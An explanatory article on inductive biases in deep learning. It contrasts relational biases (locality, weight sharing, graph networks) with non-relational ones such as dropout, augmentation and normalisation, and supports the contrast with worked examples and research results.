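# Relational and non-relational inductive biases in deep learning, and where each helps generalisation

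## What an inductive bias is and how the two kinds differ

An inductive bias is anything other than the observed data that makes a learning system more likely to reach one solution than another. Any system that learns from examples needs one, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine the answers for new cases. In deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks with many layers, inductive biases come from the network's wiring, the functions inside it, the training procedure and the way engineers prepare the data. A relational inductive bias constrains which parts of an input interact, or where the network reuses the same rule among them, while a non-relational one constrains what the network learns without specifying any such interactions.

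### Why the data cannot choose

Suppose a learner has three observations: y is 0 when x is 0, 1 when x is 1, and 2 when x is 2. The straight line $y = x$ passes through all three. So does every curve of the form

$$y = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2),$$

whatever the value of c, because the added term vanishes at 0, 1 and 2. The curves part company at x = 3, where they predict 3 + 6c. That comes to 3 if c is 0, to 9 if c is 1 and to −3 if c is −1. All of them fit the observations perfectly. Most people would still pick the line, and their reason has to come from somewhere other than the observations.

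The standard definition of inductive bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who gave it in 1980. As Ting (2025) explains in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, Mitchell meant whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another, apart from whether each of them agrees with the training examples. According to Ting, Mitchell also proved that a learner with no such basis cannot do better than memorise.

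A learner can hold a preference firmly or loosely. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the firm sort a restriction bias: allow straight lines only, so that c has to be 0. A soft bias allows curves of high order but charges for them, for instance by minimising

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$, so that a coefficient of a given size costs more the higher its power. With γ = 10, the cheapest cubic through the three points has c at about −0.01 and predicts 2.94 at x = 3, which is nearly what the line predicts. The two sorts come apart if a fourth observation turns up at, say, (3, 9). The penalised cubic can bend to meet it, while the straight-line model has to miss. In Wilson's own test, on three regression problems with training sets of varying size, a penalised fifteenth-order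 polynomial did as well as or better than an unpenalised one of second or fifteenth order throughout.

The purpose of an inductive bias is to help a learner generalise, meaning perform well on examples it did not train on. Those examples may come from the same distribution as the training set (more galaxies from the same telescope) or from a different one (galaxies from another instrument), which is called out-of-distribution generalisation. Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach a given error. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, observe that inductive biases often trade flexibility for better sample complexity. A learner with fewer candidate solutions needs less data to narrow them down. But a wrong bias can rule out the true solution. For example, if the true curve has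 c = 1, a learner that allows only straight lines will never find it, however much data it gets.

No bias is best for every problem. Under the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no labelling problems (reviewed by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that the valid lesson is that any procedure working from data alone must have some bias. Goldblum and colleagues add that real data have far more structure than the random labellings that dominate that average, so a single bias towards simple answers can work for many real problems.

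### The parts of a network

The plainest component of a neural network is the fully connected layer. It takes in a list of numbers, and each of its units computes a weighted sum of the whole list, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. In Ting's notation,

$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)} = f\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{b}^{(l)}\right),$$

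where l counts the layers, **h** is a layer's list of outputs, **W** holds the weights, **b** holds the constants and f is the activation function. (Engineers also call the constants "biases", an unrelated use of the word.) The commonest activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without some such kink between them, any number of stacked layers would collapse into a single linear one.

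Training is the search for good values of the weights and constants. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers, for example by the average squared error. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, called a mini-batch. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

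A fully connected network with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes (the universal approximation theorem). The network is therefore in much the same position as the learner with c free to vary. Many settings of its weights fit the training examples, and Ting concludes that finding the right function among them takes extensive training data.

### Invariance and equivariance

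Much of what engineers build into networks concerns transformations that ought to make no difference to the answer, or a predictable difference. Let g be a transformation of an input x, such as a shift, a rotation or a reordering. A function f is invariant under g if

$$f(g[x]) = f(x),$$

and equivariant if

$$f(g[x]) = g[f(x)].$$

Ting uses galaxies to illustrate invariance and equivariance. Rotating a picture of a galaxy doesn't change its total brightness, so total brightness is invariant to rotation. A map that marks the spiral arms should rotate with the picture, which makes it equivariant. A symmetry group is a set of transformations under which a task keeps its structure.

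A network can have such a property by construction. In the tutorial collection *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026), Qi builds a small network that classifies directed graphs (points with arrows between them). When he renumbered the points of a test graph, the network's internal outputs changed their order to match, with an error of exactly 0.0. The algebra of the layers guarantees this reordering for any weights. A network without the property built in would have to learn it from examples, and Qi notes that it would then hold only approximately.

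### The distinction of 2018

Battaglia and his 26 co-authors, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, used three terms to separate relational biases from the rest. An entity is any element that has attributes: a stone, for instance, with its size and mass. A relation is a property that holds between entities, such as "heavier than". A rule is a function that maps entities and relations to other entities and relations; the question whether X is heavier than Y is one of their examples. A relational inductive bias, in their usage, imposes constraints on relationships and interactions among entities in a learning process. Their table describes four standard components in these terms:

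| Component | Entities | Relations | Relational bias | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | Units | All-to-all | Weak | None |
| Convolutional layer | Grid elements, such as pixels | Local | Locality | Shifts in space |
| Recurrent layer | Time steps | Sequential | Sequentiality | Shifts in time |
| Graph network | Nodes | Edges | Arbitrary | Reordering of nodes and edges |

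A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across an image. A recurrent layer works through a sequence one step at a time, updating a running state by the same rule each time. A graph network applies shared functions to the nodes and edges of its input graph, and "arbitrary" in its row means that this graph, rather than the fixed architecture, determines which entities interact. "Invariance" in the last column is used loosely. A convolutional layer by itself is equivariant, since shifting the image shifts the output, and Ting explains that a later summarising step makes the final answer invariant.

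Battaglia and colleagues classify a component by asking what its rule takes as arguments, where the network reuses the rule, and which representations interact while others stay isolated. A fully connected layer takes the entire input as its argument, reuses nothing and isolates nothing, so they list its relational inductive bias as "weak".

Convolution gives quite different answers. Qi's tutorial includes a one-dimensional case, with five weights sliding along a sequence:

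$$(W * x)_t = \sum_{j=0}^{4} W_j\, x_{t+j}.$$

A one-dimensional convolution with a window of five computes each output from five neighbouring entries of the sequence, using the same five weights at every position. Entries outside the window have no influence on that output, so distant positions don't interact until later layers combine them. Convolution carries a relational bias because these constraints determine which entities interact and where a rule is reused.

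Qi also measured how much this restriction can help. He compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one of almost the same size (39,714 parameters against 39,922) on a problem from number theory. The task was to sort elliptic curves into two classes, given a sequence of 1,229 numbers for each curve, one for each prime below 10,000. Both networks trained on 13,872 curves. The fully connected network classified every training curve correctly and scored 99.13% on new curves. The convolutional network scored 99.91% on the training curves and 99.88% on new ones, which cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 0.87 percentage points to 0.03. Both networks came close to solving the task, though, and Qi treats the result as evidence of the direction of the effect but not of its size.

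### The biases outside the table

Battaglia and colleagues gave non-relational biases a single sentence, as a subject beyond the scope of their paper. The sentence lists:

- activation functions;
- weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero at every training step;
- dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training;
- normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean or size;
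- data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of training examples;
- training curricula, which arrange the examples in a chosen order;
- optimisation algorithms, the particular versions of gradient descent.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that optimisers are also a source of inductive bias. A network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers can end up in different ones, so the choice of optimiser can affect which solution the network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. As an illustration, they trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how a change in one weight affects the gradient of another, forgot less of the earlier tasks than networks trained with two common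 alternatives. Their internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions, even when the starting weights were identical. The example is small, and they present it as close to a thought experiment, but it does show that an optimiser can favour some solutions over others when the data and architecture are the same.

Dropout is harder to classify with the three probes than convolution is, but it is non-relational because it constrains the solution without specifying any interactions. The original procedure, from *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton et al., 2012), omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time a training example is presented, so that no unit can rely on the presence of any other. Dropout therefore does interfere with a rule's arguments, because about half of them are missing at any moment, but it chooses them at random,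 regardless of where the units sit or what they represent. It also involves a kind of reuse, since Hinton and colleagues describe training as a passage through a huge number of different thinned networks that all share their weights. However, this sharing is across training steps and does not apply one rule to several entities within an input. Nor does dropout permanently isolate any pair of units, because omitted units soon return.

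### Where the sorting becomes difficult

Battaglia and colleagues admit that their term is "not a precise, formal definition". *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It defines a relational inductive bias as an assumption about the relations among the entities $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in a single instance, such as the words in a sentence. The assumption takes the form of a graph that joins some entities and not others. This definition covers which entities interact, but not whether the same weights are reused across positions. A convolution with five-entry windows would have the same graph as a layer with the same windows but separate weights at each position, although the convolution is much more constrained.

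Data augmentation is hard to classify because it can teach a network what a relational architecture builds in. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) explains that an ordinary network can be expected to learn a symmetry if its training data includes slightly rotated copies of each handwritten digit with the labels unchanged. Augmentation still counts as non-relational under the probes, since it doesn't change any rule's arguments, reuse or isolation. As *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) puts it, augmentation "changes the data distribution rather than the model". It can still match a built-in symmetry on average. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the result that augmented training yields exact equivariance when averaged over random starting weights, though this doesn't guarantee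 that any single network is equivariant.

Augmentation is an inductive bias even though it adds training data, because nobody observed the extra copies. They come from an engineer's judgement about which changes preserve the label, and that judgement can be wrong. For example, a 6 is still a 6 after a slight turn but becomes a 9 after half a turn.

Batch normalisation is also hard to classify. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, rescale each activation by its mean and variance over the current mini-batch, so during training the output for one example depends on the others in the batch. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (2026) points out that the network therefore computes no fixed function of a single input without a chosen reference batch. This is an interaction between examples, but it would fall outside the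 definition by Mijangos and colleagues, which covers only entities within one instance. Examples also share a batch only by chance, and the interaction ends with training, when fixed averages replace those of the batch. The exclusion is less clear in convolutional networks, where Ioffe and Szegedy compute the mean and variance over all positions in the images as well as all examples. Distant pixels of one image therefore affect each other during training, though only through those two numbers.

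The same type of tool can also carry either kind of bias. Ordinary weight decay is non-relational because it shrinks all weights alike. Wilson describes a similar penalty for a fully connected network, which penalises the weights that a convolutional network would lack and the differences between weights that it would share. This penalty is a soft relational bias because it encourages locality and weight sharing.

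A bias can be harder to detect when it comes from the starting weights, which are not in the 2018 list. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) compared several architectures, first with random starting weights and then with starting weights from earlier training meant to instil a particular bias. The large performance differences between architectures shrank in the second case, and sometimes vanished. One network can therefore get from its starting weights a preference that another gets from its architecture, and asking about the first network's arguments, reuse and isolation would not reveal it.

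## Locality and shared weights in convolutional and recurrent networks

A convolutional layer is based on two assumptions. The first, locality, is that the layer needs to combine only nearby elements directly. The second is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so the layer can use the same learned weights at many positions, which is called weight sharing. A network can have locality without weight sharing, and comparing such a network with a convolutional one shows what sharing adds.

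### Convolution step by step

Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), and a layer that turns it into 16 feature maps of the same size. A feature map is a grid of outputs that records how strongly one pattern shows up at each position. If the layer uses windows of 3 by 3 pixels, the value of map m at row i and column j is

$$y_m(i,j) = f\Big(b_m + \sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} W_{m,c,u,v}\; x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big),$$

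where c runs over the three colours. Locality comes from the limits of the sums. Since u and v only go from −1 to 1, each output depends on nine pixels. Sharing comes from the subscripts of W, which don't include i or j, so the same weights serve every position. With separate weights for each i and j, the layer would be a locally connected one. At the borders, where the window hangs over the edge, engineers usually fill the missing pixels with zeros.

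Engineers call a set of shared weights a filter or kernel. Suppose a filter with the weights (−1, 0, 1) slides along the row of brightness values 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5. At every position with two neighbours, it subtracts the left neighbour from the right one, which gives 0, 5, 5, 0. The filter responds where dark meets light. If the edge moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 and the output becomes 0, 0, 5, 5. The response moves with the edge, even if the filter was never trained on an edge in the new position.

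The two assumptions save very different numbers of weights. The input has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and the output has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384. Leaving out the constants $b_m$, the count is:

| Layer | Weights per set | Separate sets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 | 16,384 | 50,331,648 |
| Locally connected, 3 by 3 | 27 | 16,384 | 442,368 |
| Convolutional, 3 by 3 | 27 | 16 | 432 |

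Locality cuts the count by a factor of about 114. Sharing cuts it by a further 1,024, which is the number of positions.

Battaglia and colleagues explain that both assumptions suit photographs because nearby pixels vary together much more than distant ones, and because the statistics of an image are mostly the same throughout.

The smaller number of weights can't fully explain the success of convolution. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained convolutional and fully connected networks of various widths and depths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The convolutional networks had a clear advantage regardless of the number of parameters.

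A 3 by 3 window is too small to cover a whole object such as a cat, so convolutional networks stack layers to cover a larger area. With two layers, each output depends on a 5 by 5 block of pixels, and with L layers, it depends on a block 2L + 1 pixels wide. Most designs also include pooling, which replaces each small block of a feature map with its maximum or average. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), each pooling step roughly halves the width and height, and the rule of thumb is to double the number of feature maps in the next layer.

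The same textbook includes a small test of this design, using images of 16 by 16 pixels that each contain a plus sign or a circle. The shapes appear only near the centre in training and only near the corners in testing. The convolutional network ends by keeping only the largest value of each feature map, so its decision depends on which filters responded, not where they responded. It lost no accuracy at the new positions.

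But pooling over a fixed grid of blocks can also damage translation symmetry, because a one-pixel shift changes which pixels share a block. In a test on handwritten digits in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), accuracy rose and fell periodically as the digit moved, peaking whenever the shift was a whole number of pooling blocks.

### The same rule at every time step

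A recurrent network applies similar assumptions to time. At step t, its running state **h** depends on the previous state and the current input:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = f(\mathbf{U}\,\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{V}\,\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{b}).$$

The matrices **U** and **V** have no subscript t, so the network applies the same update rule at every time step. The rule is also local because it depends only on the previous state and the current input.

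For a sequence of 100 steps with 10 measurements each and a state of 20 numbers, the recurrent update needs 20 × (20 + 10) = 600 weights. With a separate rule for every step, it would need 60,000. A fully connected layer from the whole sequence to all 100 states would need two million.

Battaglia and colleagues illustrate the assumption behind reusing weights across time steps with a sequence of physical events, whose outcome should not depend on the time of day. Electricity demand does depend on the time of day, so a recurrent network that forecasts it would need the time as an input.

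A recurrent network is less strictly local than a convolutional layer. A convolutional output depends only on the inputs in its window, whereas the recurrent state can in principle retain some information from every earlier input, though all of it has to pass through the state's 20 numbers.

### How much data each assumption saves

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) measure the separate benefits of locality and weight sharing using a task that rewards both. Each input consists of k patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1, and the network has to report the sign. Every patch also contains random noise. The pattern is like a cat that could appear anywhere in a photograph.

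They compared three networks. Each has k hidden units and adds up their outputs:

- In the fully connected network, every unit reads all kd numbers through its own weights.
- In the locally connected network, every unit reads one patch through its own d weights.
- In the convolutional network, every unit reads one patch, and all units use the same d weights.

All three use an activation function that sets small values to zero, up to a learned threshold. A trained unit can therefore output zero for a patch that holds only noise.

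Lahoti and colleagues then proved bounds on the sample complexity of each network. The table omits the noise level and logarithmic factors from these bounds. Its last column uses k = 64 and d = 48, the values for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image cut into 4 by 4 blocks.

| Network | Order of examples needed | k = 64, d = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 196,608 |
| Locally connected | between kd and k(k + d) | 3,072 to 7,168 |
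| Convolutional | at most k + d | 112 |

These bounds also omit constants, which could be large, so they do not show that 112 images are enough. They describe how the number of images needed grows with k and d. Ignoring the constants, the proven gap is a factor of kd/(k + d), or about 27 here, both for adding locality and for then adding sharing.

The factor d comes from the d unknown numbers that make up the pattern. The locally connected network also has a factor of k because it has to learn the pattern separately for each patch, and only one example in k has the pattern in any given patch. It needs on the order of d such examples per patch, so it needs on the order of kd examples in total. The convolutional network avoids the factor of k because every example improves the same weights, wherever the pattern appears.

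The fully connected network also needs more examples because its architecture doesn't divide the input into patches. It has to search for the pattern among all kd numbers, so it needs on the order of kd examples for each of the k places, or k²d in total. The convolutional bound is k + d, although one might expect d alone. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k to their analysis of gradient descent, but they allow that efficient algorithms may really need the additional examples.

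The fully connected network gains nothing from the patches in its input, provided that its random starting weights have no preferred direction. To see why, suppose we apply the same rotation of the kd-dimensional space to every input, so that each new number is a mixture of all the old ones. The patches are no longer visible, yet gradient descent learns just as well on average, because the first layer's weights rotate to match.

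The lower bound depends on this property of the training algorithm. A fully connected network can represent any function that a convolutional one can, and an algorithm that could simulate convolution within the fully connected network would need no extra data.

Equivariance may account for only part of the benefit of weight sharing. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, derived bounds for networks with a single hidden layer and found that some ways of sharing weights without equivariance give similar guarantees. They also found that locality helps generalisation, but more local filters can express less.

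### A pattern that stays in one place

Weight sharing helps in Lahoti and colleagues' task because the pattern moves, whereas Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied a pattern with a fixed position. Their input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on k consecutive values at a position the learner doesn't know. They proved that when k is about log n, gradient descent can train a convolutional network of size polynomial in n on this task in polynomial time. A fully connected network of polynomial size can fail completely.

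The failure has a similar cause to the one in the rotation argument. A fully connected network's random initial weights treat all orderings of the input alike, so k neighbouring values are no easier to find than k scattered ones. With n = 100 and k = 7, there are 94 sets of neighbouring values but about 16 billion sets in all. If the label is the product of the relevant values, the gradient at the first training step shrinks as the number of possible sets grows, and training makes no progress from the start.

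A locally connected network avoids the problem as well as a convolutional one does. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observe that the core of their proof doesn't use the shared weights, and conclude that sharing "gives no benefit" for this task. Only one position matters, so a filter that works there isn't useful anywhere else. Their convolutional network also needs separate output weights for each position to single out the one that matters.

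Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the idea on rows of n handwritten digits, where the label was whether the sum of the middle three digits was odd or even. The convolutional and locally connected networks both did well at every length, while the fully connected network got worse as the rows grew and did no better than chance at 19 digits. The locally connected network clearly beat the convolutional one. They don't explain this difference, but one plausible reason is that a shared filter also receives training signals from positions that are irrelevant to the label.

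Malach and Shalev-Shwartz take their results as a hint that locality is the main reason convolutional networks succeed. The later result of Lahoti and colleagues doesn't contradict their proof, but it limits where this explanation applies. Locality helps in both tasks, while weight sharing helps only where the same pattern can occur in several places. Photographs of cats are closer to the task in which the pattern moves.

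### Sharing when positions resemble each other

Even when a pattern recurs at every position, the benefit of sharing weights depends on how similar the positions are. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, studied this with a "teacher" network that produces the labels and "student" networks trained to reproduce them. The teacher is convolutional, so the assumption behind sharing is exactly true. Each input has P positions with D features each, where D is very large, and the students train on each example once.

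When the positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected student follows the same learning curve as the convolutional one, but exactly P times more slowly. This is because each example contributes to the shared filter's gradient from all P positions, but to each separate filter's gradient from only one.

A convolutional student needs a number of examples proportional to D when its filter is as wide as the teacher's, but on the order of D log D when its filter is wider, because the pattern can then sit at several offsets inside the filter. Training stalls at a compromise between symmetric solutions until small random differences in the starting weights favour one.

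Mori and Weber then gave every pair of positions the same correlation c. If the labels are noisy, some error remains after long training. For a small learning rate (the size of each training step), the ratio of the convolutional student's remaining error to the locally connected student's is approximately

$$1 + (P-1)\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{1+2T}{(1+T)^2 - T^2c^2}},$$

where T is the mean square of the teacher's weights. Without correlation the ratio is 1. With P = 6, T = 1 and c = 0.5, it is about 3.2. A shared filter makes related mistakes at related positions, and these add up. The mistakes of separate filters are independent and partly cancel.

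This comparison uses one learning rate for both students, which puts the convolutional student at a disadvantage. When Mori and Weber tuned the rate for each student, the convolutional one did better at long training times, and the locally connected one did better only when training was short and the correlation was strong. This result counts against the common view that sharing helps most when examples are scarce. However, the inputs are artificial, and the correlation between pixels does not fade with distance in the cases they worked out, as it does in photographs.

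Networks trained on atmospheric data can also share weights along a less obvious axis, the vertical. In *Investigating Inductive Biases for Machine Learning Emulation of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings*, Lassen, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 2,000 examples to imitate an atmospheric simulator three hours ahead. Some of their convolutional networks treated the 60 pressure levels as channels, like the colours of an image, with separate weights for each. Others also slid their filters vertically, so the same weights were used at different levels.

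A U-Net is a network that shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again. In simulations with frequent disruptions of the polar vortex, the best U-Net had an average error of 0.419 metres per second for the east–west wind in the stratosphere when it treated height levels as channels. With filters that moved through the levels, the error was 0.214, and the network had 5 million weights instead of 147 million. So sharing weights across heights helped, even though air behaves differently at different heights. But strict locality wasn't essential, since a network with attention across all three dimensions had an error of 0.181.

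### Labels that depend on absolute position

Weight sharing hurts when the same pattern requires different answers in different places. The digit experiment, where only the central three digits counted, is a simple measured case. *Parameter conditioned interpretable U-Net surrogate model for data-driven predictions of convection-diffusion-reaction processes* (2026) points out another case in physics equations, whose solutions near a boundary obey conditions that don't hold in the interior.

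When a task depends on position, the usual remedy is to supply position as an input. CoordConv (2018) adds channels containing each pixel's coordinates to the image, so that the shared filters can use them. In *Signal Intensity-weighted coordinate channels improve learning stability and generalisation*, Rao (2025) scaled the coordinates by the local strength of the signal for the task of finding locations in biomedical signals. This made training faster and generalisation better than plain coordinates did. Because both methods supply position, the comparison is weaker evidence of how badly a network performs without it.

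Convolutional networks often pick up some positional information. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), the zeros padded around the border of an image break exact equivariance, because a window that contains many of them must be near an edge.

Supplying coordinates can also harm generalisation. One experiment in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) trained models to predict air temperature in a central European region, then tested them there and in regions to the west and north. Models that depended only on relative displacements, and so were translation-equivariant, predicted about as well in the new regions. The non-equivariant models were already somewhat worse in the training region. In the west, what they had learned about particular places no longer applied, and their log-likelihood, a measure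 of how probable they had considered the true temperatures, fell below −10.

Forecasting models therefore differ in whether they receive coordinates. The rainfall model in *Event-Aware Spatiotemporal Precipitation Forecasting with Geographic Context and Physics-Guided Regularization* (2026) receives latitude and longitude, so its predictions can vary with location. The weather model in *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) leaves coordinates out to guarantee the same physics everywhere and make the model easier to move to a new region. It does receive maps of the terrain and of land and sea. This looks like a sensible compromise, since height and coastline are among the reasons location affects the weather, and they mean the same thing in a new region.

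### Long-range dependence

Locality fails when the answer depends on elements that are far apart. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz repeated their digit experiment but made the label depend on the first, middle and last digits of the row. The fully connected network now did much better than the two local ones on short rows, but all three did badly on long rows.

Training cannot make up for a window that is too small. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compares the accuracy of networks trained to label every position of a sequence with the best accuracy any method could reach from the same window. Across 35 combinations of window size and task difficulty, networks confined to a window came within 0.004 of that limit on average. In the setting where labels changed least often, a model that reached 9 positions but also used statistics pooled over the whole sequence beat the 9-position limit by 0.42 in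 accuracy.

*DNALongBench* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses real genetic data to test models on tasks in which distant stretches of DNA affect each other. In one task, a model reads about a million letters of DNA and predicts which parts touch when the chromosome folds. A light convolutional network scored 0.015 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect, while Akita, a specialised model, scored 0.230. On predicting where the cell starts to copy genes, the light network scored 0.042 and the best specialised model scored 0.733.

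Akita is largely convolutional too, so convolution as such does not explain the gap. It uses dilated filters, which read positions spaced apart. If the spacing doubles from one layer to the next, nine layers of three-weight filters can span 1,023 positions, while ordinary filters of the same size would need 511 layers. The specialised models also differ from the light network in other ways, so reach may not explain the whole gap.

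A later comparison on the same benchmark also suggests that the task matters. In *GeneZip* (2026), a U-Net scored 0.131 on the folding task, almost the same as the 0.133 scored by GeneZip, a model that compresses long DNA sequences. On predicting the starting points of gene copying, the U-Net scored 0.178 and GeneZip scored 0.336.

Recurrent networks have no fixed window, but distant inputs are still harder for them to use. If the state is a single number that keeps 99% of its value at each step and then adds the new input, an input's contribution shrinks to about 0.004% of its original size after 1,000 steps. A network can learn to retain more, but it can use information from a distant input only if that information survives every update in between.

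## Networks for sets and graphs

Convolutional and recurrent layers need a regular arrangement of their inputs, such as a grid of pixels or a line of time steps. Many collections of objects have no such arrangement. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of finding the centre of mass of the planets in a solar system. Suppose a fully connected network receives the planets' masses and positions as one list. The order of the planets doesn't affect the answer, but the network has separate weights for each place in the list, so what it learns from one ordering may not carry over to another. Ten planets have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, and in the worst case the network has to learn each one separately.

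### From a set to a graph

The remedy for a set is to apply the same function to every element and add up the results:

$$y = \rho\Big(\sum_i \phi(x_i)\Big).$$

To compute the centre of mass, φ can map a planet of mass m at position p to the pair (m, mp), and ρ can divide the sum of the second entries by the sum of the first. Planets with masses 1 and 3 at positions 0 and 4 give the pairs (1, 0) and (3, 12), which add up to (4, 12), so the centre is at 3. A sum is the same in any order, so reordering the inputs doesn't change the output, whatever φ and ρ are. This property is called permutation invariance.

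Deep Sets, a family of networks from 2017, apply one learned function to each element of a set, sum the results, and apply a second learned function to the sum. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) states that, despite this restricted form, they can approximate any continuous permutation-invariant function arbitrarily closely for sets of a fixed size.

Predicting where each planet will go next takes more than a single total, because every planet feels a different pull from the others. A second shared function can handle the pairs:

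$$x_i' = f\Big(x_i, \sum_j g(x_i, x_j)\Big).$$

Here g can compute the force of planet j on planet i, and f can compute how planet i moves as a result. Renumbering the planets renumbers the outputs in the same way, so the network is equivariant under reordering.

Often only some of the pairs matter. If the planets have moons, one might neglect the pull between moons of different planets. The sum then runs only over δ(i), the neighbours of body i:

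$$x_i' = f\Big(x_i, \sum_{j \in \delta(i)} g(x_i, x_j)\Big).$$

Four planets with ten moons each make 44 bodies and 1,892 ordered pairs. Of these pairs, 1,200 are between moons that orbit different planets. Leaving them out gives a graph with the bodies as nodes and the remaining pairs as edges.

Convolution closely resembles this formula, with pixels as nodes and the other pixels in the window as neighbours. It also has a separate weight for each offset within the window, which a graph network can reproduce if each edge records its offset.

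### One step of a graph network

The graph network block of Battaglia and colleagues extends the formula by giving attributes to the edges and to the system as a whole. Node i has the attributes $\mathbf{v}_i$, edge k has the attributes $\mathbf{e}_k$, and the whole graph has the attributes $\mathbf{u}$, which might include the strength of gravity. Each edge runs from a sender $s_k$ to a receiver $r_k$. The block then works in four stages:

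1. The edge update computes $\mathbf{e}_k' = \phi^e(\mathbf{e}_k, \mathbf{v}_{r_k}, \mathbf{v}_{s_k}, \mathbf{u})$ for every edge.
2. Aggregation adds up the new attributes of all edges that end at node i, which gives $\bar{\mathbf{e}}_i'$.
3. The node update computes $\mathbf{v}_i' = \phi^v(\bar{\mathbf{e}}_i', \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{u})$ for every node.
4. The global update computes $\mathbf{u}' = \phi^u(\bar{\mathbf{e}}', \bar{\mathbf{v}}', \mathbf{u})$ from the totals over all edges and all nodes.

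A mean or a maximum can replace the sum, since the aggregation only has to ignore order and accept any number of inputs. The three φ functions are usually small neural networks with learned weights. The following example uses ordinary physics formulas instead, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

Three balls, A, B and C, lie at rest on a level, frictionless track, at 0, 3 and 4 metres. Their masses are 1, 2 and 1 kilograms. One spring connects A to B and another connects B to C. Both springs have a natural length of 2 metres and a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre, so the first is stretched by 1 metre and the second is compressed by 1 metre. The graph represents each spring as two edges, one in each direction, because the spring acts on both balls.

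The edge update multiplies stiffness by stretch to find the force on the receiver, where a plus sign means a force to the right:

| Edge | Stretch | Force on the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| B to A | +1 m | +2 N |
| A to B | +1 m | −2 N |
| C to B | −1 m | −2 N |
| B to C | −1 m | +2 N |

Aggregation gives +2 newtons for A, −4 for B and +2 for C. The node update divides each force by the ball's mass and moves the ball for half a second. The new velocities are +1, −1 and +1 metres per second, and the new positions (old position plus new velocity times half a second) are 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 metres. Both springs are now at their natural length. The global update adds the forces over all edges, which gives zero, as Newton's third law requires, and computes the kinetic energy as 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 joules.

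Suppose the original system had a fourth ball, D, with a mass of 1 kilogram, at rest at 7 metres, and a third identical spring between C and D. The same edge function gives +2 newtons on C and −2 on D. C now has a total of +4 newtons and moves to 5 metres, while D moves to 6.5. The results for A and B don't change. The functions work unchanged and need no extra weights, whereas a fully connected network built for three balls has no input for a fourth.

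A change at D affects only C in the first step. It reaches B in the second step and A in the third. Repeating the edge and node updates is called message passing, and m rounds of it carry information across at most m edges, unless the global attributes provide a shortcut.

### What the block assumes

The block builds in three assumptions:

- **A missing edge means no direct influence.** Two nodes without an edge can still affect each other through the nodes between them.
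- **Order is irrelevant.** Where order does matter, an engineer can record each node's position as an attribute or link the nodes in a chain.
- **The same rules apply everywhere.** Any difference between two springs has to appear in their attributes. If one spring has rusted and no attribute records it, the edge function will treat it like a new one.

As in convolution, reusing the rules also makes better use of the data. Battaglia and colleagues point out that one scene with four balls, each connected to all the others by springs, provides 12 examples of the interaction, one for each ordered pair.

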